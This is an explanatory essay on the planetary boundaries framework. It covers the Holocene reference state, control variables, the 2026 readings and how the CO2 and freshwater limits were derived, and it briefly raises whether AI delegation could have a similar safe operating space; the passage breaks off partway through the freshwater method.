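# Planetary boundaries, the Holocene baseline, and whether delegation to AI could have a safe operating space

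## What are planetary boundaries, and what is a safe operating space?

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on how far people can safely alter nine processes that keep Earth's environment stable, among them the climate, the ozone layer and the cycling of nutrients through soil and water. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues proposed the first set in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009). They called the conditions within all the limits the "safe operating space for humanity". Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany now assess all nine processes each year. In their latest report, *Planetary Health Check* (2026), published on September 21, they found that Earth was past seven of the nine boundaries.

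### Thresholds, boundaries and the space inside them

The nine processes are parts of what scientists call the Earth system, which is the planet's air, oceans, ice, land and living things, all acting on one another. People are now one of the forces acting within it. These interactions give the planet some ability to absorb shocks. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) reports that land and oceans have taken up more than half of the greenhouse gases people emitted over the past 150 years, but that there are signs this uptake is weakening.

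To measure how far the system has changed, scientists need a past condition to compare it with. Rockström and colleagues chose the Holocene as this reference state, or baseline. The Holocene is the warm, relatively stable period that began about 11,700 years ago and in which people took up farming and built the first cities. The baseline describes past conditions, such as the roughly 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air before the industrial revolution, but that number alone doesn't establish how much CO2 the air ought to hold.

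No single instrument can measure the whole climate, so for each process the researchers pick one or two control variables, measured quantities that represent the whole process. The best-known control variable for climate change is CO2 concentration. Rockström and colleagues wanted variables that applied to everything a process covers, tracked changes in it reliably, and had good data available. They acknowledged that their choices were pragmatic. Some variables measure a final effect, such as the rate at which species die out. Others measure a proxy, such as the carbonate chemistry of seawater, or the human pressure itself, such as phosphorus washing into the sea.

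A threshold, or tipping point, is the value of a control variable at which a system shifts abruptly or irreversibly into another state. Melting sea ice can cause such a shift because it uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than the ice did, and the extra heat melts more ice. A threshold's location doesn't depend on human preferences, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. People do choose where to set a boundary, which Rockström and colleagues define as a value of the control variable at a "safe" distance from a threshold or from some other dangerous level. They say that choosing this distance "involves normative judgments" about what ought to be.

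Boundaries are easy to confuse with thresholds, and the glossary in *Planetary Health Check 2025* adds to the confusion by defining boundaries as "thresholds". Transgressing a boundary means passing it into a range where the risk is higher, so "seven boundaries transgressed" does not mean that seven systems have tipped.

Because the position of a threshold is uncertain, the researchers mark out a range instead of a point. They put the boundary at the lower end, where risk starts to rise, and a high-risk line at the upper end. For CO2, the boundary is 350 ppm, which the atmosphere passed in 1987 (Thompson, 2026, *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*). The high-risk line is 450 ppm, lowered from 550 ppm in the 2009 version. The 2026 reading is 426 ppm, about three quarters of the way across the range. Rockström and colleagues called this range the zone of uncertainty,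 and since 2023 it has been called the "zone of increasing risk". Katherine Richardson, the University of Copenhagen scientist who led the 2023 revision of the framework, told Thompson's magazine that it works like blood pressure, where a high reading raises the odds of a heart attack but does not guarantee one.

The CO2 boundary is clearer than some others because there are recognized thresholds beyond it, such as the loss of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Other processes have no thresholds this definite. For example, Rockström and colleagues knew of no point at which clearing land tips the whole planet into a new state. They proposed a boundary anyway, for two reasons. Cleared land stores less carbon, which pushes the climate toward its own thresholds. Collapses in many separate lakes, forests and savannas can also add up to a global problem, even if no global threshold exists.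 In such cases the boundary marks a level of risk that the researchers judged too high.

The safe operating space is the set of conditions in which every control variable is on the safe side of its boundary. Crossing even one boundary puts Earth outside this space, so a good reading for ozone cannot make up for a bad one for climate. Rockström and colleagues offer no plan for development within the space and leave societies to choose among many routes.

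However, each boundary was set on the assumption that the world is still within all the others. Seven have now been transgressed, and because the processes affect one another, the published limits are probably too generous.

### The nine processes in 2026

The 2026 readings below come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a companion to the Planetary Health Check, whose figures Globaïa also draws. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports the boundaries in the same risk zones.

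| Process | In plain words | Control variables and 2026 readings | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Greenhouse gases trap heat near Earth's surface | CO2: 426 ppm; radiative forcing (extra trapped energy): 3.1 watts per square meter | Transgressed, high risk |
| Change in biosphere integrity | Species die out, and people take much of what plants grow | Extinctions: 100 per million species per year; human take of plant growth: 21% | Transgressed, high risk |
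| Modification of biogeochemical flows | Fertilizer overloads soil, rivers and seas with nutrients | Nitrogen: 165 million tonnes a year; phosphorus: 18.2 million tonnes a year | Transgressed, high risk |
| Introduction of novel entities | Plastics, synthetic chemicals and other human inventions spread faster than anyone can test them | No numerical reading | Transgressed, high risk |
| Land system change | Farms and cities replace forest | Remaining forest: 64% of original cover | Transgressed, increasing risk |
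| Freshwater change | People disturb rivers and groundwater ("blue water") and soil moisture ("green water") | Land with disturbed streamflow: 22.6%; with disturbed soil moisture: 22% | Transgressed, increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Seawater absorbs CO2, and shells and corals become harder to build | Saturation with aragonite, a shell-building mineral: 2.85 | Transgressed, increasing risk |
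| Increase in atmospheric aerosol loading | Airborne particles dim sunlight and can shift rainfall | Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth): 0.06 | Within boundary |
| Stratospheric ozone depletion | A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light | Ozone: 286 Dobson units | Within boundary |

The seven boundaries have been crossed by very different margins. In the 2025 edition, the ocean's aragonite saturation state was 2.84, just below the minimum of 2.86. Nitrogen was at 165 million tonnes a year, far above its boundary of 62 and its high-risk line of 82.

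Climate change is in the high-risk group because of its second control variable, radiative forcing, which includes the effects of other greenhouse gases as well as CO2. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026) lists radiative forcing at 3.1 watts per square meter, with the boundary at 1 and the high-risk line at 1.5. CO2 on its own is still short of its high-risk line, so anyone who follows only that figure will underestimate how far the climate is past the boundary by the framework's own measure. Novel entities are also labeled high risk, but no measured value supports the label. The 2025 edition set the boundary at zero (no synthetic chemical released without adequate safety testing) and gave no high-risk line, so the 2026 label seems to be based more on expert judgment than on measurement.

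*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, 2026), a press release from PIK, reports that all seven transgressed processes are at their worst level so far and that only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade. But aerosol levels in South Asia are outside the safe range, although the global figure is inside it, and Sangomla reports that the ozone layer's recovery has slowed and that ozone remains below its mid-20th-century level.

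Comparing tables from different years can be misleading. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, remaining forest rose from 59% to 64% of original cover, and the share of plant growth taken by humans fell from 30% to 21%. Both changes are toward safety, but PIK says that pressure rose on every transgressed boundary that year, and forests did not grow back that fast. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), a dashboard that covers all the editions, reports that each edition scales its readings to its own definitions, so a reading can change with the science even if the planet has not changed. This probably explains these differences.

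### Where the framework came from

Rockström and 28 co-authors, including climate scientists, ecologists, water researchers and an ecological economist, published the idea in 2009, in a short paper in *Nature* and a longer one in *Ecology and Society*. They could set numerical limits for seven of the nine processes, but not for chemical pollution (now part of novel entities) or aerosols. They called these numbers "rough, first estimates only".

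They name *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and colleagues, as one precursor of the idea. *Ecological limits* recounts that Meadows and colleagues modeled industry, population, food, resources and the environment together and ran the model to 2100. With business as usual, the depletion of non-renewable resources caused a collapse. Skeptics replied that people would find more resources and use them more efficiently. So the modelers doubled the assumed stock, and pollution caused a collapse instead.

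Two other precursors are less famous but more like a planetary boundary. Safe minimum standards go back to the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup, who argued in 1952 for keeping a renewable resource above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible, unless the cost of doing so is excessive. In 1995, the German government's advisory council on global change introduced the tolerable windows approach, which starts with the climate outcomes that would be intolerable and works backward to the emissions that would still avoid them. Rockström and colleagues saw their own advance as setting limits on the processes by which the planet regulates itself, whereas much of the earlier argument had been about resource stocks and economic growth.

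The framework has had two major revisions, in 2015 and 2023, and PIK has issued a yearly Planetary Health Check since 2024. The number of transgressed boundaries has risen since 2009, when there were three (climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle). By 2015 there were four, which *Environmental footprint family to address local to planetary sustainability* lists as climate change, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and land system change. There were six in the 2023 revision, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. The number rose partly because the planet's condition worsened and partly because scientists measured more boundaries. Novel entities, for example, could not have counted as transgressed in 2009 because nobody had yet set a limit for them.

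The cryosphere, the planet's ice, snow and frozen ground, is a candidate for a tenth boundary. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed in *Science* a safe operating space for it with four control variables: land ice, sea ice, snow cover and permafrost temperature. *Earth's frozen landscapes have been pushed beyond safe planetary limits* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2026) reports that all four are already past safe levels. For land ice, this depends on counting melt that past warming has made unavoidable. The ice still in place today is slightly above the proposed limit. The count of seven out of nine does not include the cryosphere.

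### From a description to a limit

Early in their paper, Rockström and colleagues argue that complex societies grew up in Holocene conditions and have come to depend on them, so the Holocene range should serve as "a scientific reference point for a desirable planetary state". The whole framework depends on this step, from the 2009 numbers to the proposed limits for ice. The phrase combines a claim about what the planet was like with a claim about what is desirable. Ice cores and other records can show how much CO2 the air held over the past 11,700 years, but not whether anyone should keep it near that level or how much risk is acceptable in departing from it. How did a description of the past become a limit on action, and is the reasoning sound?

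If it does, the same steps might be useful for delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. A safe operating space for delegation would need a reference state, a measurable variable to represent the process, and some idea of where the danger lies, so that a limit could be set short of it. It is not obvious that any of these exists for AI.

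## Why is the Holocene the reference state?

Rockström and colleagues based their choice of the Holocene on how far people had come to depend on it. On their account, its stability led people to invest heavily in their natural environment for the first time, when earlier people had only exploited it. Such investments are hard to move. A port at today's sea level, or an irrigation canal that suits today's rainfall, loses much of its value if the sea or the rain shifts. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

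1. Complex societies have existed only in the Holocene, so nobody knows whether any other state of the planet could support them.
2. Today's societies depend on Holocene conditions.
3. People should not risk the conditions they depend on when they don't know whether they could live with the alternatives.
4. So people should keep the planet in a state like the Holocene.

Evidence can support or undermine the claims about what the Holocene was like and how much people depend on it. The conclusion about how people ought to act also depends on a rule against risking Holocene conditions when knowledge is lacking. Someone could agree that societies grew up in the Holocene and depend on it, but reject the rule because they think faster economic growth is worth the risk or that rich societies will cope with whatever comes.

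The rule is easy to miss in the 2009 paper because a single word expresses it: people have become so dependent on what they built in the Holocene that they "must" take its range as the reference. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) are a little more open about it in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, which presented the 2023 revision, writing that it is "clearly in humanity's interest" not to risk changing global conditions so markedly.

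The rule is sensible when the possible loss is large and permanent, because a society that has been too cautious can speed up later but cannot rebuild an ice sheet. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strong. It would have ruled out farming for foragers 12,000 years ago, who depended on wild food and did not know whether they could live on crops. It should also specify how large a risk is too large and who may accept it for others.

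### How stable was the Holocene?

The main evidence that the Holocene was stable comes from global measures. Richardson and colleagues report that Earth's average surface temperature varied by only about ±0.5°C from roughly 9,000 years ago until the Industrial Revolution. They put the growth of land plants at 55.9 ± 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, a variation of about 2%. Global rainfall was also steady, particularly from the middle of the Holocene onward.

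The climate of the last ice age was much less stable than the Holocene's. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) collects records of it from ice, lake beds and the sea floor. Sediments off California show water temperatures varying by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Greenland's ice shows that warm or cold spells often began and ended abruptly, and some spikes lasted only a decade or two.

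The global temperature range starts about 9,000 years ago, so it leaves out the Holocene's first 2,700 years, when people in the Near East were already domesticating wheat and barley. The global figure for plant growth, 55.9 billion tonnes, comes from a model, which is weaker evidence than a direct record.

A global average can also stay stable while whole regions change. The Sahara is now the world's largest source of dust, but from about 14,500 to 5,000 years ago it had vegetation and many lakes and wetlands. Richardson and colleagues mention this when they discuss airborne particles, not when they argue for the baseline. Researchers think a change in the monsoon rains, reinforced by feedbacks between plants, dust and climate, ended the green Sahara and displaced settlements across parts of Africa and Asia. During the Little Ice Age (roughly 1550 to 1800), extreme years caused famines in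 Europe, though Richerson and colleagues consider that episode very mild by ice-age standards.

The Holocene was "stable" in the sense that global averages were stable compared with an ice age. Its conditions were not safe for people living beside a Saharan lake 5,000 years ago. Even if the planet returned to its exact Holocene averages, a region could still dry out. This weakens the case for using the Holocene as a guarantee of safety more than it weakens the case for caution, since nothing suggests that larger global changes would make regional ones milder.

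Researchers still disagree about whether the Holocene's stability was natural. Rockström and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of people affecting the whole Earth system until very recently. But the paleoclimatologist William Ruddiman had already argued in 2003 that farmers who cleared forests from about 8,000 years ago kept CO2 rising when it would otherwise have fallen, and that rice paddies later did the same for methane. Other researchers attribute most of the CO2 rise to slow changes in the oceans.

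The 2023 paper contains a hint that early land use was not negligible. By its model's estimate, land plants produced 54.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 1700 and would have produced 56.2 billion without farming. Richardson and colleagues still call this "Holocene-like", but 54.7 billion is just below the bottom of their Holocene range.

If Ruddiman is right, the preindustrial CO2 level of 280 ppm was partly the result of human activity, and so was the Holocene climate. The claim that societies depend on Holocene conditions would still hold, because people adapted to the climate they had, whatever its cause. But it would be harder to assume that every human departure from the natural course increases the danger, since one may have helped keep the climate steady.

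### Does the planet return to the Holocene after a disturbance?

A period can be stable because nothing disturbed it, or because it recovered from disturbances. The difference matters for the framework because people can safely alter the planet only if it can absorb some of what they do. Harteg, Wunderling and Donges (2026) tested this with a simple computer model of the ice-age cycles in *Quantifying resilience in non-autonomous and stochastic Earth system dynamics*.

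The model simulates global ice volume, CO2 and temperature. Slow changes in Earth's orbit drive it by altering how much summer sunlight reaches the far north. Ice volume is measured on a scale from 0, the preindustrial amount, to 1, the amount at the peak of the last ice age. The model calculates temperature and CO2, then updates the ice, in steps of 1,000 years. It also keeps a running record of the previous 30,000 years of ice, which makes large ice sheets collapse faster than they grew. After tuning, the simulated ice volume matched a reconstruction from past sea levels quite well over 800,000 years (a correlation of 0.89).

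Harteg and colleagues first ran the model 1,000 times with small random nudges to the ice at every step. At each moment they counted the share of runs that were within 0.001 of the undisturbed path. A share near 1 means the nudges hardly mattered. The share was usually low during ice ages because the runs had drifted apart. It rose sharply when the ice sheets melted and stayed high into the warm periods, or interglacials.

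Next they gave the ice a single push of up to 0.01 in either direction, in 20 runs from each of 800 starting points, or 16,000 runs in total. They continued each run for a million years after the push and recorded how long it took to return to within one millionth of the original path and stay there. Recovery generally got faster as the model approached a warm period. The Holocene and an interglacial about 400,000 years ago stood out, probably because both were unusually long and gave the runs more time to converge.

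However, the model does not let ice volume fall below its preindustrial level. In a warm period the runs reach this floor and can't spread out below it, so they may look more stable than the real climate would be. Harteg and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the runs' convergence while the ice sheets were still melting, before the floor took effect. That is better evidence, but it is about how the planet enters a warm period, not how firmly it stays in one.

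The size of the random nudges is another weak point. The mismatch between the model and the reconstruction suggested nudges about 100 times larger than those used in the study. At that size, the ice-age cycle largely disappeared from the runs, so the study used a smaller value that preserved it.

Harteg and colleagues set human emissions to zero and disturbed only the ice. The most important limitation for planetary boundaries is that the floor prevented any run from having less ice than the preindustrial world, even though warming reduces ice. Their results provide some evidence that a Holocene climate recovers from small natural disturbances, but almost none about whether it would recover from 426 ppm of CO2. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Boundary Initiative Newsletter* (2026) is less careful, describing the climate as "far more resilient" in warm periods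 and linking this to current warming without mentioning the floor.

The study also treats the Holocene as one stretch of the Earth's changing path, which in the past always led to another ice age. Rockström and colleagues expected the Holocene to last thousands of years more without human pressure, and Harteg and colleagues cite an estimate that the greenhouse gases already in the air may delay the next ice age by over 100,000 years. Even so, the baseline does not represent a permanent natural state. The researchers chose the Holocene because people built their societies in it.

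### Did a stable climate cause farming?

The claim that Holocene stability allowed complex societies to develop depends mostly on the history of farming, since cities and states came after it. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012), in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, complained that the 2009 paper offered no evidence of a causal link, only a reference that did not support it and a graph on which farming appears at about the time the climate stabilized. The criticism of that paper is fair, but Richerson and colleagues had made a causal case in 2001.

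They argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory in the Holocene. Even now, they note, bad weather destroys perhaps 10% of a country's crops. If droughts and floods that now come once a century came once a decade, early farmers would have faced crippling losses in most years. Farmers would also have needed many generations to develop crops, balanced diets and new ways of dividing work, and the climate kept changing faster than that. Once the climate settled, groups that farmed could feed more people on the same land and gradually displaced those that did not.

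The best evidence comes from a cold snap called the Younger Dryas, which lasted from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. During the mild spell before it, people of the Natufian culture in the Near East had settled in villages and lived partly on wild wheat and barley. When the cold and rapid climate swings returned, they went back to a mobile life. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants after the climate stabilized again. CO2 kept rising throughout the cold snap, so a shortage of CO2 can't easily explain the retreat, which points to climate variability as a cause in its own right.

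Even so, Richerson and colleagues said they could not tell whether variability, drought or low CO2 had been the main obstacle to farming during the ice age as a whole. The air then held only about 190 ppm of CO2, compared with about 250 ppm at the start of the Holocene. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) places more emphasis on low CO2. At 180 to 200 ppm, the wild ancestors of many crops grew so poorly that planting them offered little advantage over foraging. If low CO2 was the main obstacle, farming began because CO2 rose, and the stable climate only coincided with that rise.

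The economist Matranga argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that farming began because changes in Earth's orbit made the seasons more extreme. On this account, people who faced a lean season every year began to store food and had to settle near their stores, which made farming much easier to invent. Matranga notes that places near the equator had a suitable climate for tens of thousands of years without anyone farming there. In Matranga's data, an extra 8°C between summer and winter is associated with farming starting about 1,000 years earlier. This is partly compatible with the case for stability, because storing food for the winter works best when winters are predictable. But Matranga also cites work by Ashraf and Michalopoulos that suggests more stability is not always better, since it found that farming came later both where temperatures varied a lot from year to year and where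 they varied very little.

Improving local conditions may have mattered as well as stability. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *New Clues to the Origins of Agriculture* (2018) describes a study that used data on modern hunter-gatherers to model past populations. Where farming began, conditions had been getting better, which produced food surpluses and denser populations.

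A stable climate was not enough to produce farming. People in most of western North America hunted and gathered until Europeans arrived, although much of the region resembles the Near East. Some records suggest that the previous interglacial also had about 10,000 years of steady climate, but nobody farmed then, perhaps because humans still lacked the necessary culture. Where people did farm, the effects were slow to appear. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) reports that the first farming populations of the Fertile Crescent grew no faster than those of North American hunter-gatherers, and that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene.

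Some evidence suggests that climate stability still mattered after farming began. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) compared population growth in Holocene Europe with the climate record. Growth tracked climate stability more closely than how warm or wet the climate was, and shifts in any direction seem to have been harmful. This is a correlation on one continent, but it supports the idea that farming societies adapt to their existing climate and suffer when it changes.

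It seems likely that the Holocene climate permitted farming, but unlikely that its stability alone produced it. The ice-age evidence is of limited use for planetary boundaries, however, because all of it compares the Holocene with a colder, drier and more erratic world with less CO2. People are now making the planet warmer and adding CO2, so farming will not face most of the obstacles it faced in the ice age. Only variability could be a problem again, and only if a warmer climate is also more erratic.

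People's current dependence on Holocene conditions is a better argument for the baseline than the history of farming. Billions of people rely on crops, coastlines and water supplies that suit the present climate, and that would be true even if farming had begun for some unrelated reason.

### What about the gains people made by leaving the Holocene?

Nordhaus and colleagues, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, doubt that people depend on most Holocene conditions. They make an exception for the climate, where they see "very good reasons" to prefer the Holocene. For forest cover, nitrogen and biodiversity, they find little evidence that Holocene levels were especially good for people. Fertilizer and irrigation were essential to the enormous growth in food production over the past century. Cleared land feeds the world, and fossil fuels have so far brought immense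 net benefits. In recent decades, human welfare has improved even as most ecosystem services have declined.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries* (2012), by the same three writers, concludes that distance from the Holocene is a "highly misleading" measure of sustainability, because so much of the change since then has been good for people.

The dates in the 2023 revision strengthen their case. Richardson and colleagues calculate that people crossed the boundary for human use of plant growth in the late 19th century, and the two freshwater boundaries in 1905 and 1929. If so, most of the modern growth in population and income happened after all three had been crossed. Anyone who holds that societies depend on staying within these limits has to explain why they prospered after exceeding them.

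One possible explanation is that the harm is delayed. A society can live well for a long time while running down its forests, soils and groundwater, so its success so far doesn't prove that it can continue. This explanation is plausible, but it is a forecast and needs evidence about when and how the harm will occur.

Another reply is that the benefits came from the activities and not from the changes to the planet. This works well for fossil fuels, because people wanted heat and power, not CO2, and other energy sources can supply both. It works much less well for land, water and nitrogen, where the control variable measures the useful activity itself. Growing wheat on forested land, for example, requires clearing the forest. So the objection is strong for those processes and weak for climate change, where the critics themselves make an exception.

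Nordhaus and colleagues also accuse the framework of confusing "what is" with "what ought to be". This is only partly fair, since Rockström and colleagues said openly that setting boundaries involves normative judgments. But Nordhaus and colleagues do point to a revealing line in the supplement to the 2009 paper, which describes the religious idea of "preservation of the Creation" as very close to the framework's assumption that people should sustain a desired Holocene state. They take this as a partial admission that the framework treats the Holocene as valuable for its own sake. If that were the real reason for the baseline, no evidence about human welfare could count against it. The argument from dependence is more modest. Its proponents value the Holocene only as far as people need it, so they have to show that need for each process separately.

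### What does "Holocene-like" mean?

Richardson and colleagues want Earth to remain in a "Holocene-like" interglacial state, in which its environmental functions and life-support systems stay similar to those of roughly the past 10,000 years. The framework doesn't aim to restore the Holocene itself, so it leaves room for farms, cities and fertilizer. They think feeding 10 billion people within the boundaries is theoretically possible, but only with far-reaching changes in how people produce food and how much they demand. This partly answers the critics, since limiting land clearing doesn't require reversing all of it.

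Most of the boundaries are outside the range of Holocene conditions. The CO2 boundary, for example, corresponds to roughly 1°C of warming, while Holocene temperatures varied by half a degree. The extinction boundary is ten times the assumed natural rate. Richardson and colleagues justify this by the planet's capacity to absorb disturbance. They judge from modeling and the record of earlier interglacials that Earth would probably stay in a stable, Holocene-like state if people respected all the boundaries at once.

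But "Holocene-like" has no precise limit. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a theory for identifying when a rising risk of losing such a state becomes a very high one. So if a planet 1°C warmer than it was before industrialization still counts as Holocene-like, the term alone gives no reason to exclude one that is 1.5°C warmer.

The Holocene provides the zero of the scale. The center of the framework's circular diagram stands for average Holocene conditions, and the researchers measure outward from there. This gives them a starting point but doesn't determine how large a departure is dangerous, just as setting zero Celsius at the freezing point of water doesn't determine which body temperature is a fever.

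The choice of baseline still affects the percentages. Extra CO2 has made plants grow faster, so land plants now produce more than they did in the Holocene. The amount people took in 2020 was 23.5% of what plants would have produced that year without human land use, but 30% of the Holocene average. Richardson and colleagues use the Holocene average because the extra growth removes CO2 from the air, and they don't want people to treat it as available to harvest. Both figures are above their high-risk line of 20%, but the Holocene baseline makes the overshoot look considerably larger.

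For two of the nine processes, the boundary does come from the baseline. The boundary for novel entities is zero untested chemicals, which is also the preindustrial value. For freshwater, the researchers put the boundary near the top of the range of variation between 1661 and 1860, and assume those two centuries represent the Holocene. They call the freshwater boundary preliminary and highly precautionary, because they don't yet know how much harm different levels of disturbance would do.

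For the other processes, the researchers need more than the Holocene baseline to set a boundary. CO2 concentrations of 320, 350 and 400 ppm are all above anything in the Holocene, so setting the boundary at one of them requires evidence about what happens at each level and a decision about how much risk to take.

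## How does a reference state become a numerical limit?

Rockström and colleagues derived limits such as 350 ppm of CO2 from the Holocene baseline in five steps. They chose a process, picked a control variable to represent it, fixed the baseline, estimated the range over which risk rises, and put the boundary at the safe end of that range. Most later boundaries follow roughly the same steps, but the reasons for the final number differ a lot between processes.

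### Which steps are measurement and which are judgment?

In a box in the 2009 paper, Rockström and colleagues list the points at which value judgments affect a boundary. For climate change, the steps divide roughly like this:

| Step | For climate change | What evidence can settle (descriptive) | What people have to choose (normative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a process | Warming from greenhouse gases | Whether the process helps regulate the planet | Which changes are unacceptable, and over what time span |
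| 2. Choose a control variable | CO2 concentration and radiative forcing | How closely the variable tracks the process | How much accuracy to give up for convenience |
| 3. Fix the baseline | 280 ppm | What past conditions were | Whether those conditions are the right reference |
| 4. Estimate where risk rises | 350 to 450 ppm | How likely each outcome is at each level | Which outcomes count as harm, and how much risk is "high" |
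| 5. Set the boundary | 350 ppm | Nothing further | How much risk to accept |

The time span in step 1 can change a limit by a large factor. According to models, a sustained increase of only 20% over the natural flow of phosphorus into the sea could have triggered the ancient losses of oxygen in the deep ocean. Rockström and colleagues still allowed about ten times the natural flow, because another such event was probably more than 1,000 years away. They wanted limits within an "ethical time horizon", short enough that today's decisions matter and long enough to cover many generations. Someone who cared equally about people 10,000 years from now could accept the same chemistry but want a far lower limit.

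Step 2 depends on convenience as well as technical judgment. In the supplement to the 2015 revision, Steffen, Rockström and colleagues explain that the best control variable for nitrogen would be the amount that flows from soil into rivers and lakes, since that is what feeds harmful algae. They chose the amount that farmers add to their fields because it is easier to measure and easier for governments to control. This is sensible for a limit meant to guide action, but it measures the damage less directly, because the same tonne of fertilizer can do much more harm in one place than in another.

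Step 5 is the most clearly normative. According to the box, a boundary's position depends on how much risk "the global community is willing to take" and on how well societies could cope, for example whether coastal towns could handle a rising sea. But Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024), in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, write that the boundaries rest purely on biophysical grounds, with no allowance for human needs or feasibility. These claims seem hard to reconcile. The most charitable reading is that the researchers don't loosen a boundary just because it would be expensive to respect. Even so, they chose the safe end of the range over the middle, a choice that measurements of ice or oceans could not determine.

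### From a zone of uncertainty to a zone of increasing risk

In 2009, the range between the boundary and the high-risk line represented uncertainty about where a threshold is. Rockström and colleagues listed several causes of this uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge about the thresholds, feedbacks from other processes, and not knowing how long a variable can stay too high before the system tips. When Richardson and colleagues renamed the range in 2023, they explained that its limits depend on more than scientific uncertainty in the usual sense.

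The new name changes what a reading inside the zone means. In 2009, it meant that a threshold might or might not have been crossed, and that research could narrow down where it was, just as an engineer could inspect a bridge to narrow down its unknown weight limit. The 2023 meaning is closer to that of speeding up on an icy road, where every bit of extra speed makes a crash more likely and there is no single speed at which the danger starts. Better research can show how steeply the risk rises, but it can't shrink the zone to a point.

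The two meanings overlap. If a threshold exists but its location is unknown, the chance of having passed it grows as the reading moves through the zone, so the risk increases too. But risk can also increase without any threshold. The new name therefore suits processes such as land clearing and freshwater change, which the old name fit poorly because nobody has found a global threshold for them.

The change also makes it harder to derive a boundary from evidence alone. A threshold is a fact about the planet that people can look for. But if risk rises gradually, so that it is slightly higher at 350 ppm than at 340 and slightly higher again at 360, people have to decide how much risk is worth worrying about before they can say where the zone begins.

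The upper end of the zone has the same problem. Richardson and colleagues describe the high-risk zone as the region where Earth has left interglacial conditions "with high confidence". Because they can't say exactly where it begins, they shade their diagram gradually from yellow through red to purple, following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The 450 ppm figure is therefore better treated as a rough marker of gradually rising risk than as a sharp threshold.

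### Climate: starting from a suspected threshold

The climate boundary comes mainly from the history of ice. Over the past 65 million years the planet cooled, and falling CO2 seems to have been the main cause. Rockström and colleagues cite work by the climate scientist James Hansen and others, which found that Earth was largely free of ice until CO2 fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. If large ice sheets could not form above that level, they might not survive a return to it. The original range therefore ran from 350 to 550 ppm, and Rockström's team set the boundary at the lower end. The present high-risk line of 450 ppm was the middle of that range.

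The weak point of this argument is that it uses the level at which ice sheets formed to estimate the level at which they would melt. An existing ice sheet reflects sunlight, and its surface is high up where the air is cold, so it can survive in a climate too warm for a new one to form. Today's ice sheets may therefore disappear only at a higher level than the one at which they formed. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty but do not correct for it.

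"A safe operating space for humanity" gave two other reasons for caution. First, climate models at the time estimated about 3°C of warming for a doubling of CO2, but they included only fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. Adding slow ones, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C. Second, at the 2009 level of 387 ppm, Arctic summer sea ice was already retreating quickly and Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice. These observations are evidence independent of the ancient threshold. They suggest that 387 ppm was already too high if the goal is to keep the ice, but they can't show whether the right limit is 350 ppm or 370 ppm.

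Richardson and colleagues later used a computer model of the Earth system to test where the CO2 and forest boundaries had been placed. They held CO2 at 350, 450 or 550 ppm, combined each level with different amounts of forest, and simulated almost 800 years. With CO2 and forests at their boundaries, roughly where they were in 1988, land temperatures were no more than 1.3°C above the preindustrial level by the end. Land warming was about 2.6°C with both at their high-risk lines, and about 3.4°C with 550 ppm and still less forest.

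They concluded that these results support putting the boundaries at the safe end of the zone. The results do support the general claim that a planet with less CO2 and more forest stays closer to the Holocene. But the lowest level they tested was 350 ppm and the next was 450 ppm, so the simulations can't show that risk starts to rise at 350 ppm rather than at 320 or 390.

Rockström and colleagues contrasted their boundary with the international goal of limiting warming to 2°C, which they described as a mixture of scientific projections, value judgments about which impacts are acceptable, and political guesses about what is realistic. They presented their own number as following from what is needed to avoid crossing thresholds. The contrast is fair about politics, since they made no concession to what governments might agree to. It is less fair about value judgments, because "avoid" could mean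 a 1% chance of crossing a threshold or a 30% chance, and the ice record can't be used to decide which risk is acceptable.

### Freshwater: starting from past variability

For freshwater, the researchers had no suspected global threshold to start from, so they based the boundary on preindustrial variation. Porkka, Virkki and colleagues (2022), in *Global water cycle shifts far beyond pre-industrial conditions*, worked out the numbers that the 2023 revision used. Their method for streamflow was as follows:

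1. They took simulations of 200 preindustrial years from several global water models, with CO2 fixed at 286 ppm and no change in land use. The years carry the dates 1661 to 1860 but don't reproduce the actual weather of those years.
2. They divided the land into cells up to about 50 kilometers across. For each cell and each calendar month, they found the 5th and 95th percentiles, the values that 5% and 95% of the simulated results fall below.
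3. They counted any month outside this range as a deviation. A July with less streamflow than 95% of preindustrial Julys in the same cell was a dry deviation, and one with more than 95% of them was a wet deviation.
4. They added up the area of all cells with deviations and averaged it over each year, which gave a percentage of the world's ice-free land.
5. They took the median preindustrial year, 9.4%, as the baseline, and the 95th percentile of the preindustrial years, 10.2%, as the boundary.

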